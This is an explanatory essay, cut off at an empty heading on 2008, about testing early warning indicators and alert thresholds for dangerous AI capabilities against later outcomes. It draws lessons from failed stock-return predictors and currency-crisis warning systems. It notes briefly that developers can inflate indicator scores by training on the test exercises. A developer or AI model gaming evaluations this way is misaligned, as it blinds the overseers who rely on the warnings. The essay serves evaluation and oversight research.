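# Testing early warning indicators of dangerous AI capabilities on new data

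## What an early warning indicator is and what testing it out of sample means

An early warning indicator of dangerous AI capabilities is a measurement people use to tell whether a dangerous capability or harm is approaching. That capability or harm is the indicator's target. For instance, a company might give each new AI model a set of questions about laboratory work to predict when models will be able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The score on the questions is the indicator, and the ability to guide the amateur is the target. Other candidate indicators include the computing power used to train a model, scores on general tests, the length of the tasks a model can finish, and the dates that expert forecasters give.

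Most of these proposals are only a few years old, and researchers have checked few of them against later events. Economists have tested their own indicators this way for much longer, and many published predictors of stock returns failed on new data. An AI indicator could fail in the same way, even if it describes existing models well.

### Why companies and governments want a warning

Safeguards against a dangerous capability can take a long time to build, and some do not exist yet. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) gave the example of getting a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, which he described as an open problem with no guarantee of when it will be solved. Another example is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from thieves who have help inside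 the company. If a quick and cheap measure removes a risk, developers can take it as soon as the risk looks plausible, but they need advance warning for expensive measures.

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. It was also dealing with a security incident that involved the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, and many other jobs sat idle until engineers had moved them into better isolated computing environments. With a longer warning, OpenAI might have done some of this work before it had the model.

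Developers also test their models only at intervals. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model (one of its most capable) before first releasing it, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if it judges that they have changed enough. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a general risk report every three to six months and adds further analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. The most realistic tests are too expensive to run on every model, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Between tests, a model can become more dangerous even without further training. Its performance depends heavily on elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best results from it through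 tools, prompts, additional training or more computing power, and outsiders often find better methods in the months after release. Developers therefore need to leave a margin between a model's test result and the level of capability they consider dangerous.

Governments do not train these models and depend largely on what the developers measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how lawmakers have begun to build on the companies' own policies. Developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. An indicator in a company's framework can therefore have legal force even if no one has tested it.

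### How safety frameworks use indicators

Most of these documents are based on the if-then commitment, in which a company commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model if those safeguards are missing. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. He proposed six, including the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. In his account, a good tripwire is part of a plausible story of how harm would happen, calls for safeguards that are hard to provide, and might be crossed fairly soon. The capability must also pose a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.

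A tripwire is the level of capability at which the danger begins. A company that finds its model has already crossed a tripwire has had no warning, so it also needs an earlier signal. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations" in the first version of its framework. It planned to run these tests often enough to be warned before a model reached a "critical capability level", its name for a tripwire.

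The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and keeps the term. For each critical level, Google now sets an "alert threshold", which a model should trigger if it might reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model triggers it, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which in most cases centres on safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. Google also allows for more frequent tests, or a different threshold, if progress becomes so fast that its "safety buffer" is too small. Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels" for less severe dangers, and the early warning evaluations cover these too.

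It is unclear how much notice such tests give in practice. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a speaker said that Google DeepMind's tests should trigger some time before a capability becomes critical. The speaker added that the existing tests imitated the threats but were much too easy for a pass to justify drastic action, and that developers still had to build tests hard enough to do so.

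OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed beforehand as a sign that a model *may have reached* a dangerous level. Slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, then check the automated result. An indicative threshold detects a capability that may already be there, whereas Google's alert threshold is meant to warn of one that may emerge before the next assessment. OpenAI does start work on safeguards before a formal finding if a model appears likely to reach a dangerous level. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework.

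### Indicator, threshold, target and harm

Suppose a company writes 100 short exercises that each require a model to find a flaw in a small program. The indicator is the number of exercises a model solves. The company decides to raise the alarm when a model solves 60, which is the alert threshold. The company fears a model that can break into a well-defended network, from the first scan to the stolen files, with nobody guiding it. That ability is the target. The capability threshold sets how much of that ability counts as dangerous, which could be success in at least half of the attempts on a realistic copy of such a network. The harm would be a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital.

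In March the company's best model solves 48 exercises. In June a new one solves 63, which triggers the warning. The target event occurs the following January, when a later model breaks into the copied network in six attempts out of ten. The lead time is the seven months between the warning and this event. No hospital has closed, because during that time the company restricted access to the model and hospitals repaired their systems.

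Each step can fail. If the exercises have leaked into the training data, the score rises without any improvement in skill. A threshold of 90 might trigger the alarm only after the target had appeared. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on criminals, defenders and institutions, which no test of a model can capture. In Karnofsky's example, the first incidents of fraud might lead banks to invest in better detection before criminals could do very great damage. OpenAI's framework lists capability and harm in separate columns of a table for much the same reason.

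An indicator of capability should therefore be tested against the capability rather than the harm. If the warning in the example were judged by the harm, it would look mistaken, even though it was right and people acted on it. But testing against the capability means that someone has to measure the capability by a method other than the indicator. Karnofsky suggests a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Even a limit eval takes place under controlled conditions, so a model that passes one might still be of little use to a real attacker.

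An indicator can err in two ways. In a miss, the target arrives without a warning. In a false alarm, somebody gives a warning and the target does not arrive. A false alarm may delay a useful product, while a miss may leave a dangerous model in use without safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers prefer to test too many models closely rather than too few. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of warnings that prove right, and recall is the share of arrivals that had a warning:

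- precision = correct warnings / (correct warnings + false alarms)
- recall = correct warnings / (correct warnings + misses)

A lower threshold usually improves recall but lowers precision. With a threshold of zero, the company in the example would never miss anything, but it would warn constantly and people would ignore it. A warning also needs a deadline. Without one, whoever issued it can always deny that it was a false alarm by saying the target is still coming.

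The Astra case shows how hard lead time can be to measure. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, the higher of the two in its framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model had reached that level. The statements are 25 days apart, but both concern the same model, which may have had the capability all along. The first is therefore better described as a suspicion that OpenAI later confirmed than as a forecast. OpenAI came closer to giving an early warning in June 2025, when it set out its preparations as its models approached the lower level, High, in biology.

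### A rule that fits ten models and fails on three

In-sample fit is how well a rule matches the data used to choose it. Out-of-sample performance is how well the rule does on other data. The gap between them can be very wide.

Suppose that the researchers in the invented case had found their threshold of 60 by looking back at ten models, each from a different developer. They noted each model's score and whether its developer had, within the next twelve months, a model that could break into the copied network. Seven models scored 12, 19, 25, 31, 38, 44 and 52, and none of their developers had such a model in that time. The other three scored 63, 67 and 71, and all of their developers did. The rule "warn at 60 or above" is right for all ten models. Then three more developers release models.

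| Model | Score | Warning | Target within twelve months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh | 74 | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Twelfth | 55 | No | Yes | Miss |
| Thirteenth | 81 | Yes | No | False alarm |

The eleventh developer had trained its model on many similar exercises. The twelfth gave its next model much better tools, which mattered more for a long break-in than for short puzzles. The thirteenth had a model that was excellent at finding single flaws but lost track in longer operations, and its next model did too. Someone who predicted "no" every time, because most earlier developers had not reached the target, would have been right twice. A simple forecast like this is called a naive rule, and an indicator must beat it to be useful.

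The perfect score on the first ten models was weaker evidence than it looked. There are 120 ways to pick three models out of ten, so a measure unrelated to the target has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking exactly the right three at the top. Researchers who try 100 such measures, each independent of the others, have a 1 − (119/120)^100, or about 57%, chance of finding at least one perfect fit. They can then set the threshold between the top three models and the other seven, and report a rule that classifies all ten correctly.

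Real measures of AI models are usually related to one another, because models have grown larger, more expensive and better at most tasks over the same few years. This makes the problem worse in another way. If the three successful developers also had the three newest models, any quantity that rises with time, even the release date, would fit perfectly.

### Why a correlation is not yet a prediction

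A very common kind of evidence has the same problem. Researchers give two tests to the same group of models in the same month, find that the scores rise together, and conclude that one test predicts the other. If *x* is a model's score on the exercises and *y* is its ability to break into networks, the researchers have compared *x* at time *t* with *y* at time *t*. A warning requires a link between *x* at time *t* and *y* at time *t + h*, where *h* is long enough for someone to build safeguards. If both abilities appear in the same model, the correlation may be close to perfect even though the lead time is zero. The correlation also doesn't show that the link will hold for the next model, whose developer may have trained it in a new way.

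Correlations of this kind can let a test that is easier to run stand in for a harder one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers use realistic attack simulations to work out what score on a narrower test should worry them. Karnofsky would choose easy-to-run tests of skills that a model must have to pass the limit eval, so that failing one is good evidence that the danger is absent today. Neither approach estimates how long a company has before a model becomes dangerous.

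### Backtests and prospective tests

One remedy is to hold some data back. Researchers with thirteen past models can choose their rule using ten and test it on the other three. This is a backtest, and in the invented case it would have shown at once that the rule fails. But the researchers may already know how the last three models turned out, and may unknowingly lean towards measures that suit them. They may also discard a rule that fails and try others until one passes, by which time the three models have become part of the sample used to choose the rule.

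In a prospective test, the researchers fix the indicator, the target, the threshold and the date in writing before anyone knows the outcome. In the invented case, they might write, "If a developer's model solves at least 60 of these 100 exercises, then within twelve months that developer will have a model that succeeds in half of its attempts on the copied network. If none of the developer's models solves 60, the developer will not have such a model by then." A year later, anyone can count the misses and false alarms. One correct prediction could be luck, so an indicator should also beat a naive rule over many cases.

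Company frameworks seldom contain statements that outsiders could score in this way. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument about safety, which may be sensible while the science is young but leaves the indicator undefined until the decision is made. Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies and found that all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, with thresholds that often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Google's alert thresholds come closer to a testable rule, but its framework gives no figures for them. Google may also move a threshold after a model has crossed it, so an outsider would need to know what the threshold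 was on the day of the alert.

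## Stock return predictors and why most failed on new data

Financial economists have often tried to predict stock market returns. These returns are public and go back more than a century, so anyone can work out what a published method would have forecast. By 2001 many economists considered it settled that returns could be predicted. Lettau and Ludvigson, who proposed a new predictor that year, described the predictability of returns from financial ratios as "now widely accepted". In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2007) re-tested the best-known predictors on data up to 2005 and found that most forecast worse than a plain average of past returns.

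### The equity premium

The equity premium is the return on the stock market, including dividends, minus the interest rate on safe short-term government debt. In the United States it averaged 4.85% a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79 percentage points, so most years were far from the average. Economists wanted to know whether they could use current data to predict if the next year's premium would be above or below average.

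Many of their candidates compare share prices with something more solid. The dividend-price ratio, for instance, divides the dividends that companies paid over the past twelve months by the current price of their shares. When it is high, shares look cheap, and an investor might expect good returns. Other candidates include interest rates, inflation, and the amount of new shares that companies issue. Researchers usually test a predictor *x* with a regression, which fits a straight line to past data:

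equity premium in year *t* = a + b × (*x* in year *t* − 1) + error

The slope *b* measures how much the premium tends to change when the predictor was higher the year before. If *b* is zero, the predictor is useless and the best forecast is the average premium so far, which is the naive rule.

### Replaying the forecasts

An ordinary regression uses all the years at once, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Welch and Goyal instead made each forecast using only data from earlier years. Their data on the investment-to-capital ratio, which compares business investment across the economy with the existing stock of capital, start in 1947. They fitted the line to the first 20 years and forecast the next year's premium. Then they added that year to the data, fitted the line again, forecast the following year, and repeated this through 2005. They updated the historical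 average every year in the same way.

To compare the two sets of forecasts, they squared each year's error, so that large errors count heavily, and calculated

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictor) / (sum of squared errors of the historical average)

Perfect forecasts would give an out-of-sample R² of 1, or 100%. Zero means that the predictor did as well as the historical average, and a negative value means that it did worse. Suppose the premium in three successive years is 12%, −8% and 6%. The historical average forecasts 5% each year, so its squared errors are 49, 169 and 1, totaling 219. A predictor forecasts 9%, 6% and −2%, so its squared errors are 9, 196 and 64, totaling 269. Its out-of-sample R² is 1 − 269/219, or about −23%, even though it beat the average in the first year.

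The in-sample R² has the same form, but the line and the average both come from the full set of data. A fitted line can always do at least as well as the average there, because it can set its slope to zero. Out of sample there is no such floor. These are some of Welch and Goyal's results for annual forecasts, which include a small penalty for each coefficient they had to estimate:

| Predictor | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
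|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.49% | −2.06% | −15.14% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20% | −1.72% | −29.31% |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | 6.63% | −1.77% | −18.02% |
| Share of equity in new corporate financing | 9.15% | 2.04% | −15.33% |

Only the last of these beat the historical average over the whole period, and it did so because of the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. Welch and Goyal also put nearly all their predictors into one regression. This "kitchen sink" model had an in-sample R² of 13.81% and an out-of-sample R² of −139.03%. Its typical error was about six percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average. The regression had so many slopes that it could fit chance patterns in past years very closely, and its forecasts extended those patterns into the future.

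Lettau and Ludvigson's predictor, cay, shows how easily later information can slip into an out-of-sample test. It measures whether people are consuming more or less than their wealth and income would normally imply. Lettau and Ludvigson estimated the normal relationship from their full sample, even in the test they described as out-of-sample. Estimated this way, cay had an out-of-sample R² of 16.78%. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated it each year using only the data then available, the R² fell to −4.33%.

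Welch and Goyal ran a backtest, and its design favored the predictors. They chose predictors from published articles and tested them partly on the same years that had made them look good. Someone in 1965 also could not have known which predictors later researchers would consider worth testing.

### The newer predictors

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, later tested 29 newer variables from 26 papers, along with the 17 original ones, on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer statistically significant even in-sample, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced links as strong as theirs. The samples still included the years in which economists had first found those links. Half of the remaining variables performed poorly out of sample, so at most about ten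 of the 29 passed both tests.

An online table by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, gives the results one by one, with data up to 2020. It also gives the slope of the regression in each half of the sample. Three of its rows look like this:

| Predictor | Data | In-sample R² | Slope, first half | Slope, second half | Out-of-sample R² |
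|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Pruitt | Monthly | 3.79% | 1.08 | 0.48 | −2.21% |
| cay | Quarterly | 0.17% | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57% |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | Quarterly | 3.90% | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26% |

Kelly and Pruitt's predictor, published in 2013, combines the valuation ratios of many groups of shares. It fits monthly data very well in-sample, and by that measure alone it would have rated about as highly as the investment-to-capital ratio. But it forecast new data less accurately than the historical average did. The slope for cay changed sign between the two halves of the sample, so a forecaster who had learned from the early data would have expected high returns later when low ones were more likely. By 2020, cay's in-sample link to returns had almost vanished too.

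The investment-to-capital ratio survived, although its slope also shrank by more than half. Its history shows why no single backtest should be treated as final. It failed the annual test in 2005, but Welch and Goyal noticed that it did much better over five-year periods. In 1997 it predicted a slightly negative premium over the five years from 1998 to 2002, while the historical average predicted about 31%. The actual premium was −23%. They called the result promising but declined to endorse it on so few observations. The later quarterly result is encouraging, though it comes from a different forecasting period and a sample that still includes the old data.

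Of the table's 54 rows, 16 have a positive out-of-sample R². Nine of those 16 are not significant in-sample, and Welch and colleagues advise readers to ignore such variables, since a predictor that doesn't fit the past has probably beaten the average by luck. The remaining seven rows cover five variables, because two appear twice. The five are the investment-to-capital ratio, the Treasury-bill rate, consumption growth and two measures from company accounts.

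### Why so many failed

Some of these predictors probably never worked. The American stock market has only one history, and economists have searched it repeatedly. Welch and Goyal cite a study by Pesaran and Timmermann that considered 512 combinations of variables. In a search that large, some combinations will fit the past by chance.

A researcher who tests only one predictor also has many choices to make, such as the first year of the data and whether to forecast months or years. In *Forking paths in financial economics*, Coqueret (2024) ran equity premium regressions under many such choices and recorded the t-statistic for each, which is the estimated slope divided by its standard error. Economists usually call a result significant when its t-statistic exceeds about 2. Each additional choice widened the average range of t-statistics by at least 30%. If that widening compounds, five free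 choices make the range nearly four times as wide, and a researcher who wants a significant result has a good chance of finding one. Changing the period altered the results substantially, but changing the method of estimating the slope had very little effect.

Journals then filter results further, because editors and authors prefer notable findings. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, describe every reported effect as the sum of the true effect, mistakes by the authors, and sampling error, which is chance variation in the data. If only large effects are published, the published studies will tend to be those in which mistakes and chance pushed the result upwards, so published effects will be too large on average, even if every author is honest.

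Chen and Zimmermann mainly review predictors of which shares will do better than others, and these have held up far better than predictors of the whole market. They cite a study by McLean and Pontiff of 97 such predictors, whose returns between the end of the original sample and publication were only 26% lower than in the sample. Chen and Zimmermann could reproduce nearly all the published findings they examined. Of the 207 predictors in their own collection, 74 had t-statistics above 4, which luck would produce about once in 16,000 tries. They estimate that publication bias accounts for 10% to 15% of the published returns. For predictors of the whole market's return (the equity premium), they found poor replicability and much weaker statistics, which imply a far larger bias. That conclusion rests on only two surveys, both by Goyal, Welch and their co-authors.

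A predictor can also stop working because people use it. If investors learn that certain shares tend to do well, they buy them immediately, which raises the price and leaves later buyers with lower returns. In the studies that Chen and Zimmermann review, the returns on share predictors eventually fall by about half, much more than the initial 26%. Publication bias should show up as soon as the original sample ends, so Chen and Zimmermann attribute the further decline to real changes in returns. Investors' use of predictors is a less convincing explanation for the equity premium, because some predictors failed before anyone could have read about them. The book-to-market ratio forecast poorly from 1975 to 2000, but the articles that Welch and Goyal cite for it appeared in 1997 and 1998.

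In other cases the relationship seems to have changed, or to have depended on one unusual episode. American share prices fell by about 40% between October 1973 and September 1974, during the oil shock, and then partly recovered. Many predictors owe much of their apparent skill to those years. Welch and Goyal found that no predictor beat the historical average in annual forecasts over the following 30 years, unless it used information from after the forecast date, as the original cay did. They don't think researchers should simply discard the oil shock, since a good forecast of a crash is valuable. But several good years in a row during one crisis are much weaker evidence than the same number spread over a century.

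What a ratio indicates can change over time. Companies have increasingly returned money to shareholders by buying back shares instead of paying dividends, so the same low dividend-price ratio was a weaker sign of expensive shares in 1995 than in 1955. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, consider this a likely reason the ratio predicted returns poorly after 1980.

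### In defence of return prediction

Campbell and Thompson disputed that the predictors were useless, arguing that no sensible investor would have followed the regressions as literally as Welch and Goyal's test did. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, which in theory implied high returns. But the regression had so little data that its slope had the wrong sign, and it forecast a negative premium. Campbell and Thompson set the slope to zero whenever its sign contradicted theory, and set the forecast to zero whenever it was negative. These two rules almost always improved the results and never made them worse. For the valuation ratios, they also tried deriving the slope from a simple theory of share prices instead of fitting it to past returns. The monthly out-of-sample R² then ranged from 0.24% to 0.97%, compared with −0.66% to 0.32% for the unrestricted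 regressions.

Those figures look tiny, but Campbell and Thompson showed that they can be worth a lot. Let *S* be the Sharpe ratio of the stock market, its average premium divided by its standard deviation. For an investor who weighs average return against risk, a predictor raises the average return on the portfolio by a proportion of roughly

R² / S²

when both quantities are small. In monthly data S² is about 1.2%. A predictor with an out-of-sample R² of 0.43% therefore raises the average return by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. Part of that gain is a reward for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs. Campbell and Thompson added that a much larger R² would be suspicious, because anyone who had such a predictor could quickly become rich.

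Welch and Goyal tested the two sign rules and found them less helpful. Of the eleven predictors that were significant in-sample in monthly data, seven still had a negative out-of-sample R². Much of the improvement also came from the ban on negative forecasts, which replaced the regression's forecast with zero in 54% of all months for one version of the dividend ratio. Many predictors had produced forecasts that were too low during the long boom of the 1980s and 1990s, and the ban limited the damage. Campbell and Thompson proposed their rules after that boom had ended, so their success is also a backtest. However, the theory behind the rules is much older than the data on which they improved the forecasts, so a lucky fit is less likely than it would be for a rule with no such basis.

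Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, questioned the out-of-sample test itself. He simulated a world in which returns are predictable and changes in expected returns account for all the movement in the dividend yield. In 30% to 40% of the simulations, forecasts did at least as badly out of sample as real ones had, because there were too few years of data to estimate the slope well. A predictor can therefore do poorly out of sample even if its relationship with returns is real. Campbell and Thompson also note a bias against predictors. A useless one should score slightly below zero on average, because using it requires estimating one more number than using the historical average does.

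Cochrane looked for evidence in dividend growth instead. If shares are expensive relative to dividends, either dividends will grow quickly or returns will be low, since otherwise nothing would make the ratio of price to dividends vary. In the data, the ratio does not predict dividend growth at all. Cochrane found that if returns were unpredictable, dividend growth would look this unpredictable in only 1% to 2% of samples.

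Welch and Goyal answered the complaint about weak tests by pointing out that most of the forecasts did well early and badly late. A shortage of data alone would have made them poor at first and better as the years accumulated. Welch and Goyal also simulated a world in which the book-to-market ratio had a stable relationship with returns. In the runs where the ratio was significant in-sample, it significantly beat the historical average out of sample 67% of the time, and none of the simulations produced a result as bad as the real one. Cochrane's objection that the test has little power applies to the dividend yield, but not to a predictor such as the book-to-market ratio. He also accepted the results as an important caution for anyone who wants to use these forecasts in real time. Someone who needs a warning has to forecast in real time, and gains little from a real relationship that nobody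 can estimate soon enough.

The latest dispute concerns very large models. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that forecasts of the American market generally improve as a model gains parameters, even when it has more parameters than observations. This contradicts the usual lesson of the kitchen sink regression. They report large out-of-sample gains over simpler models.

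Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, examined a version that turns a few predictors into thousands of variables and trains on only twelve months of data. He showed that its forecast is just a weighted average of those twelve returns, with more weight on recent months. Trading on the forecast is in effect a bet that recent gains will continue, and the bet is smaller when the predictors are volatile. That strategy happened to do well in the historical data. When Nagel gave the method artificial data in which gains tended to reverse, it produced the same strategy and did badly, so it had not learned from the data how returns behave. Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the challenges from a group of recent critics have "little bearing" on the original theory or results. The argument is still open, but Nagel's experiment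 shows that a method can succeed out of sample for a different reason from the one its inventors give.

Researchers keep finding methods that beat the historical average on old data. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, add random numbers to the list of predictors, which steadies the estimates when there are many variables and few observations. They obtained an out-of-sample R² of about 1.2% for the equity premium, while the competing methods had negative values. The result may well be sound, but researchers have tried so many methods on the same historical record that each new success is weaker evidence than the first would have been, and only future returns can provide a clean test.

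### Which explanations could apply to AI

A published predictor of high stock returns may stop working because investors act on it and move the price. AI capabilities have no such price, and a model does not lose the ability to break into a network because somebody forecast it. But developers can still affect how well an indicator works by training models on a published test. They may also slow down after a warning, as OpenAI did in August 2026, which can delay the predicted capability and make a sound warning look like a false alarm.

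Campbell and Thompson's reason for expecting only weak predictors does not apply to AI either. Competition among investors limits how predictable returns can be, but nothing similar stops a measurement of today's models from forecasting next year's capabilities very well. However, the past average would be much easier to beat for AI, because AI capabilities have mostly risen, while stock returns vary around a fairly steady level, so a continued trend is usually a fairer naive rule.

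Chance findings and flexible analysis are at least as great a danger in AI research as in finance, because researchers have only a few years of data from a small number of developers and many tests to choose from. Their problem is therefore more like predicting the equity premium, which has a single history, than comparing thousands of shares. Publication bias is also likely, but its direction is harder to guess, because startling results attract attention while companies may have commercial or legal reasons to withhold alarming ones.

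Unstable relationships may be the most serious problem, because developers change how they train models far more often than companies change how they pay their shareholders. An indicator that fits well only because of one sudden improvement in training would have the same weakness as the predictors that depended on the oil shock. Researchers could also easily repeat the mistake in the original test of cay by re-running an old model with better tools and plotting the new score at the model's original release date. Nobody had that score at the time, so a fair backtest has to use the score that was available then.

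## Warning indicators for financial crises

Financial crises are more like dangerous AI capabilities than monthly share returns are, in that they happen much less often and a country either has one or doesn't. The out-of-sample R² is a poor fit for such events because it compares the sizes of numerical errors. Forecasters of crises need to count misses and false alarms instead.

In the 1990s economists built several warning systems for currency crises, in which investors sell a country's currency until the exchange rate collapses or the central bank has spent much of its foreign reserves defending it. The Asian crisis of 1997 tested these systems, and the global crisis of 2008 tested the ideas behind them again.

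### The signals method

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed monitoring variables that tend to behave unusually before a crisis, such as exports and the real exchange rate (a currency's value adjusted for inflation). When a variable passes its threshold, this is treated as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

The thresholds are percentiles of each country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator gives a signal whenever a country's credit growth is in the top fifth of its record. The percentile is the same for every country, but a volatile economy needs a bigger change to reach it than a calm one. Kaminsky and colleagues also used a threshold to define a crisis. They combined the monthly fall in the currency and the monthly loss of reserves into one index, and counted a crisis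 when the index was more than three standard deviations above its average.

Each month in each country then belongs in one of four boxes. Here are some made-up counts for 200 months:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 12 (hits) | B = 36 (false alarms) |
| No signal | C = 8 (misses) | D = 144 (correct silences) |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator gives a signal in calm times with how often it does so before a crisis:

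noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

In the example, the ratio is (36/180) / (12/20), or 0.33. An indicator that gave signals at random would score about 1, and lower is better. For each variable, Kaminsky and colleagues chose the percentile that minimized the ratio.

That choice can favor an indicator that rarely signals. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the signals in the example to six, with four hits and two false alarms. The ratio improves greatly, dropping to (2/180) / (4/20), or 0.06, even though the indicator now misses 16 of the 20 months it should have caught.

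### Weighing misses against false alarms

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, dealt with this by asking how much the user minds each kind of error. They defined a loss

L = θ × C / (A + C) + (1 − θ) × B / (B + D)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on misses. A policymaker who ignores the indicator and never acts has a loss of θ, and one who always acts has a loss of 1 − θ. The indicator is worth having only if it does better than the cheaper of these two naive rules:

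usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − L

With θ at 0.5, the loss for the table above is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the usefulness is 0.2. The stricter threshold has a usefulness of only 0.09, despite its excellent noise-to-signal ratio. If θ is 0.2, the loss for the original table is 0.24 and the usefulness is −0.04, so a policymaker who dislikes false alarms that much should ignore the indicator.

θ is easy to misread because the weights apply to shares of months rather than counts. The example has 20 months before a crisis and 180 calm ones, so with θ at 0.5, one missed month counts as much as nine months of false alarms.

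Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators on 18 rich countries to see how well each predicted the start of a costly asset price boom within the next six quarters. They counted a boom as costly if three years of unusually weak economic growth followed it. With θ at 0.5, the best indicator was the global private credit gap, which measures how far lending to households and firms, relative to GDP, is above its trend. It gave a signal in 82% of the quarters before a costly boom and in 32% of the others, for a usefulness of 0.25. With θ at 0.2, the highest usefulness of any indicator was only 0.03.

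This matters because Alessi and Detken thought central bankers usually have a θ below 0.5. A central bank that ends a boom faces public anger if the warning was false, and may face it even if the warning was correct, because the public doesn't see the crash the bank prevented.

### Models from before 1997 and the Asian crisis

In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how well three models proposed before 1997 would have helped an analyst predict the Asian crisis. They re-estimated each model on data from before the crisis and compared its forecasts with what happened. This was a much tougher test than an ordinary backtest because the models predated the crisis.

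One was the signals method, in a later version that combines the variables into a single probability of crisis and gives more weight to those with low noise-to-signal ratios. Berg and Pattillo counted a warning whenever the probability was above 25%. For 23 countries, from May 1995 to December 1996, they got these results:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 31 | 52 |
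| No warning | 91 | 286 |

The model missed three quarters of the months before a crisis. It still did better than guessing, because a crisis followed 37% of its warnings and only 24% of the months without a warning. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.61, which would normally count as informative, but its usefulness was only about 0.05 with θ at 0.5, and 0.01 with θ at 0.4. Predicting "no crisis" every time would have caught no crises but been correct in 73% of cases, compared with 69% for the model.

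Even these results rest on fewer than 460 independent observations. The data cover 23 countries over 20 months, so a single crisis can account for 20 of the 122 observations in the left-hand column.

The model was somewhat better at showing which countries were most vulnerable. Its ranking explained 28% of the variation in the actual ranking by severity. But it put Thailand, which had the worst crisis of the 23, in 16th place, and Indonesia, which had the third worst, in 18th. Throughout 1996 it gave Brazil and the Philippines a crisis probability above 30%, but neither went on to have one by the model's definition.

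The other two models did no better than guesswork. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had designed theirs to explain why some countries suffered more than others after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. It accounted for 69% of the variation among 20 countries, but it used seven coefficients. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to the 1997 Asian crisis, the most successful variant accounted for 5%. Tornell later changed the model slightly and reported that, fitted to the Mexican crisis alone, it predicted the Asian one well. But he made those changes after 1997, and Berg and Pattillo cite a study by Bussière and Mulder in which the new version did poorly on the crises of 1998.

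The third model, by Frankel and Rose, used annual data and defined a crisis as a fall in the currency of at least 25% that was also much larger than the previous year's. The Asian currencies collapsed late in 1997, so on annual figures none of the Asian countries met this definition that year. Berg and Pattillo therefore could not count hits and misses, and instead compared the model's ranking of countries with how far each currency fell.

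Others were more optimistic about the signals method. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian crises were not a new type, since they too had struck economies already in distress. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, extended the method and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, though it had several weaknesses. Both were writing after these crises had happened. Berg and Pattillo also point out that governments and creditors may react to a signal and avert the crisis.

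### Who suffered in 2008

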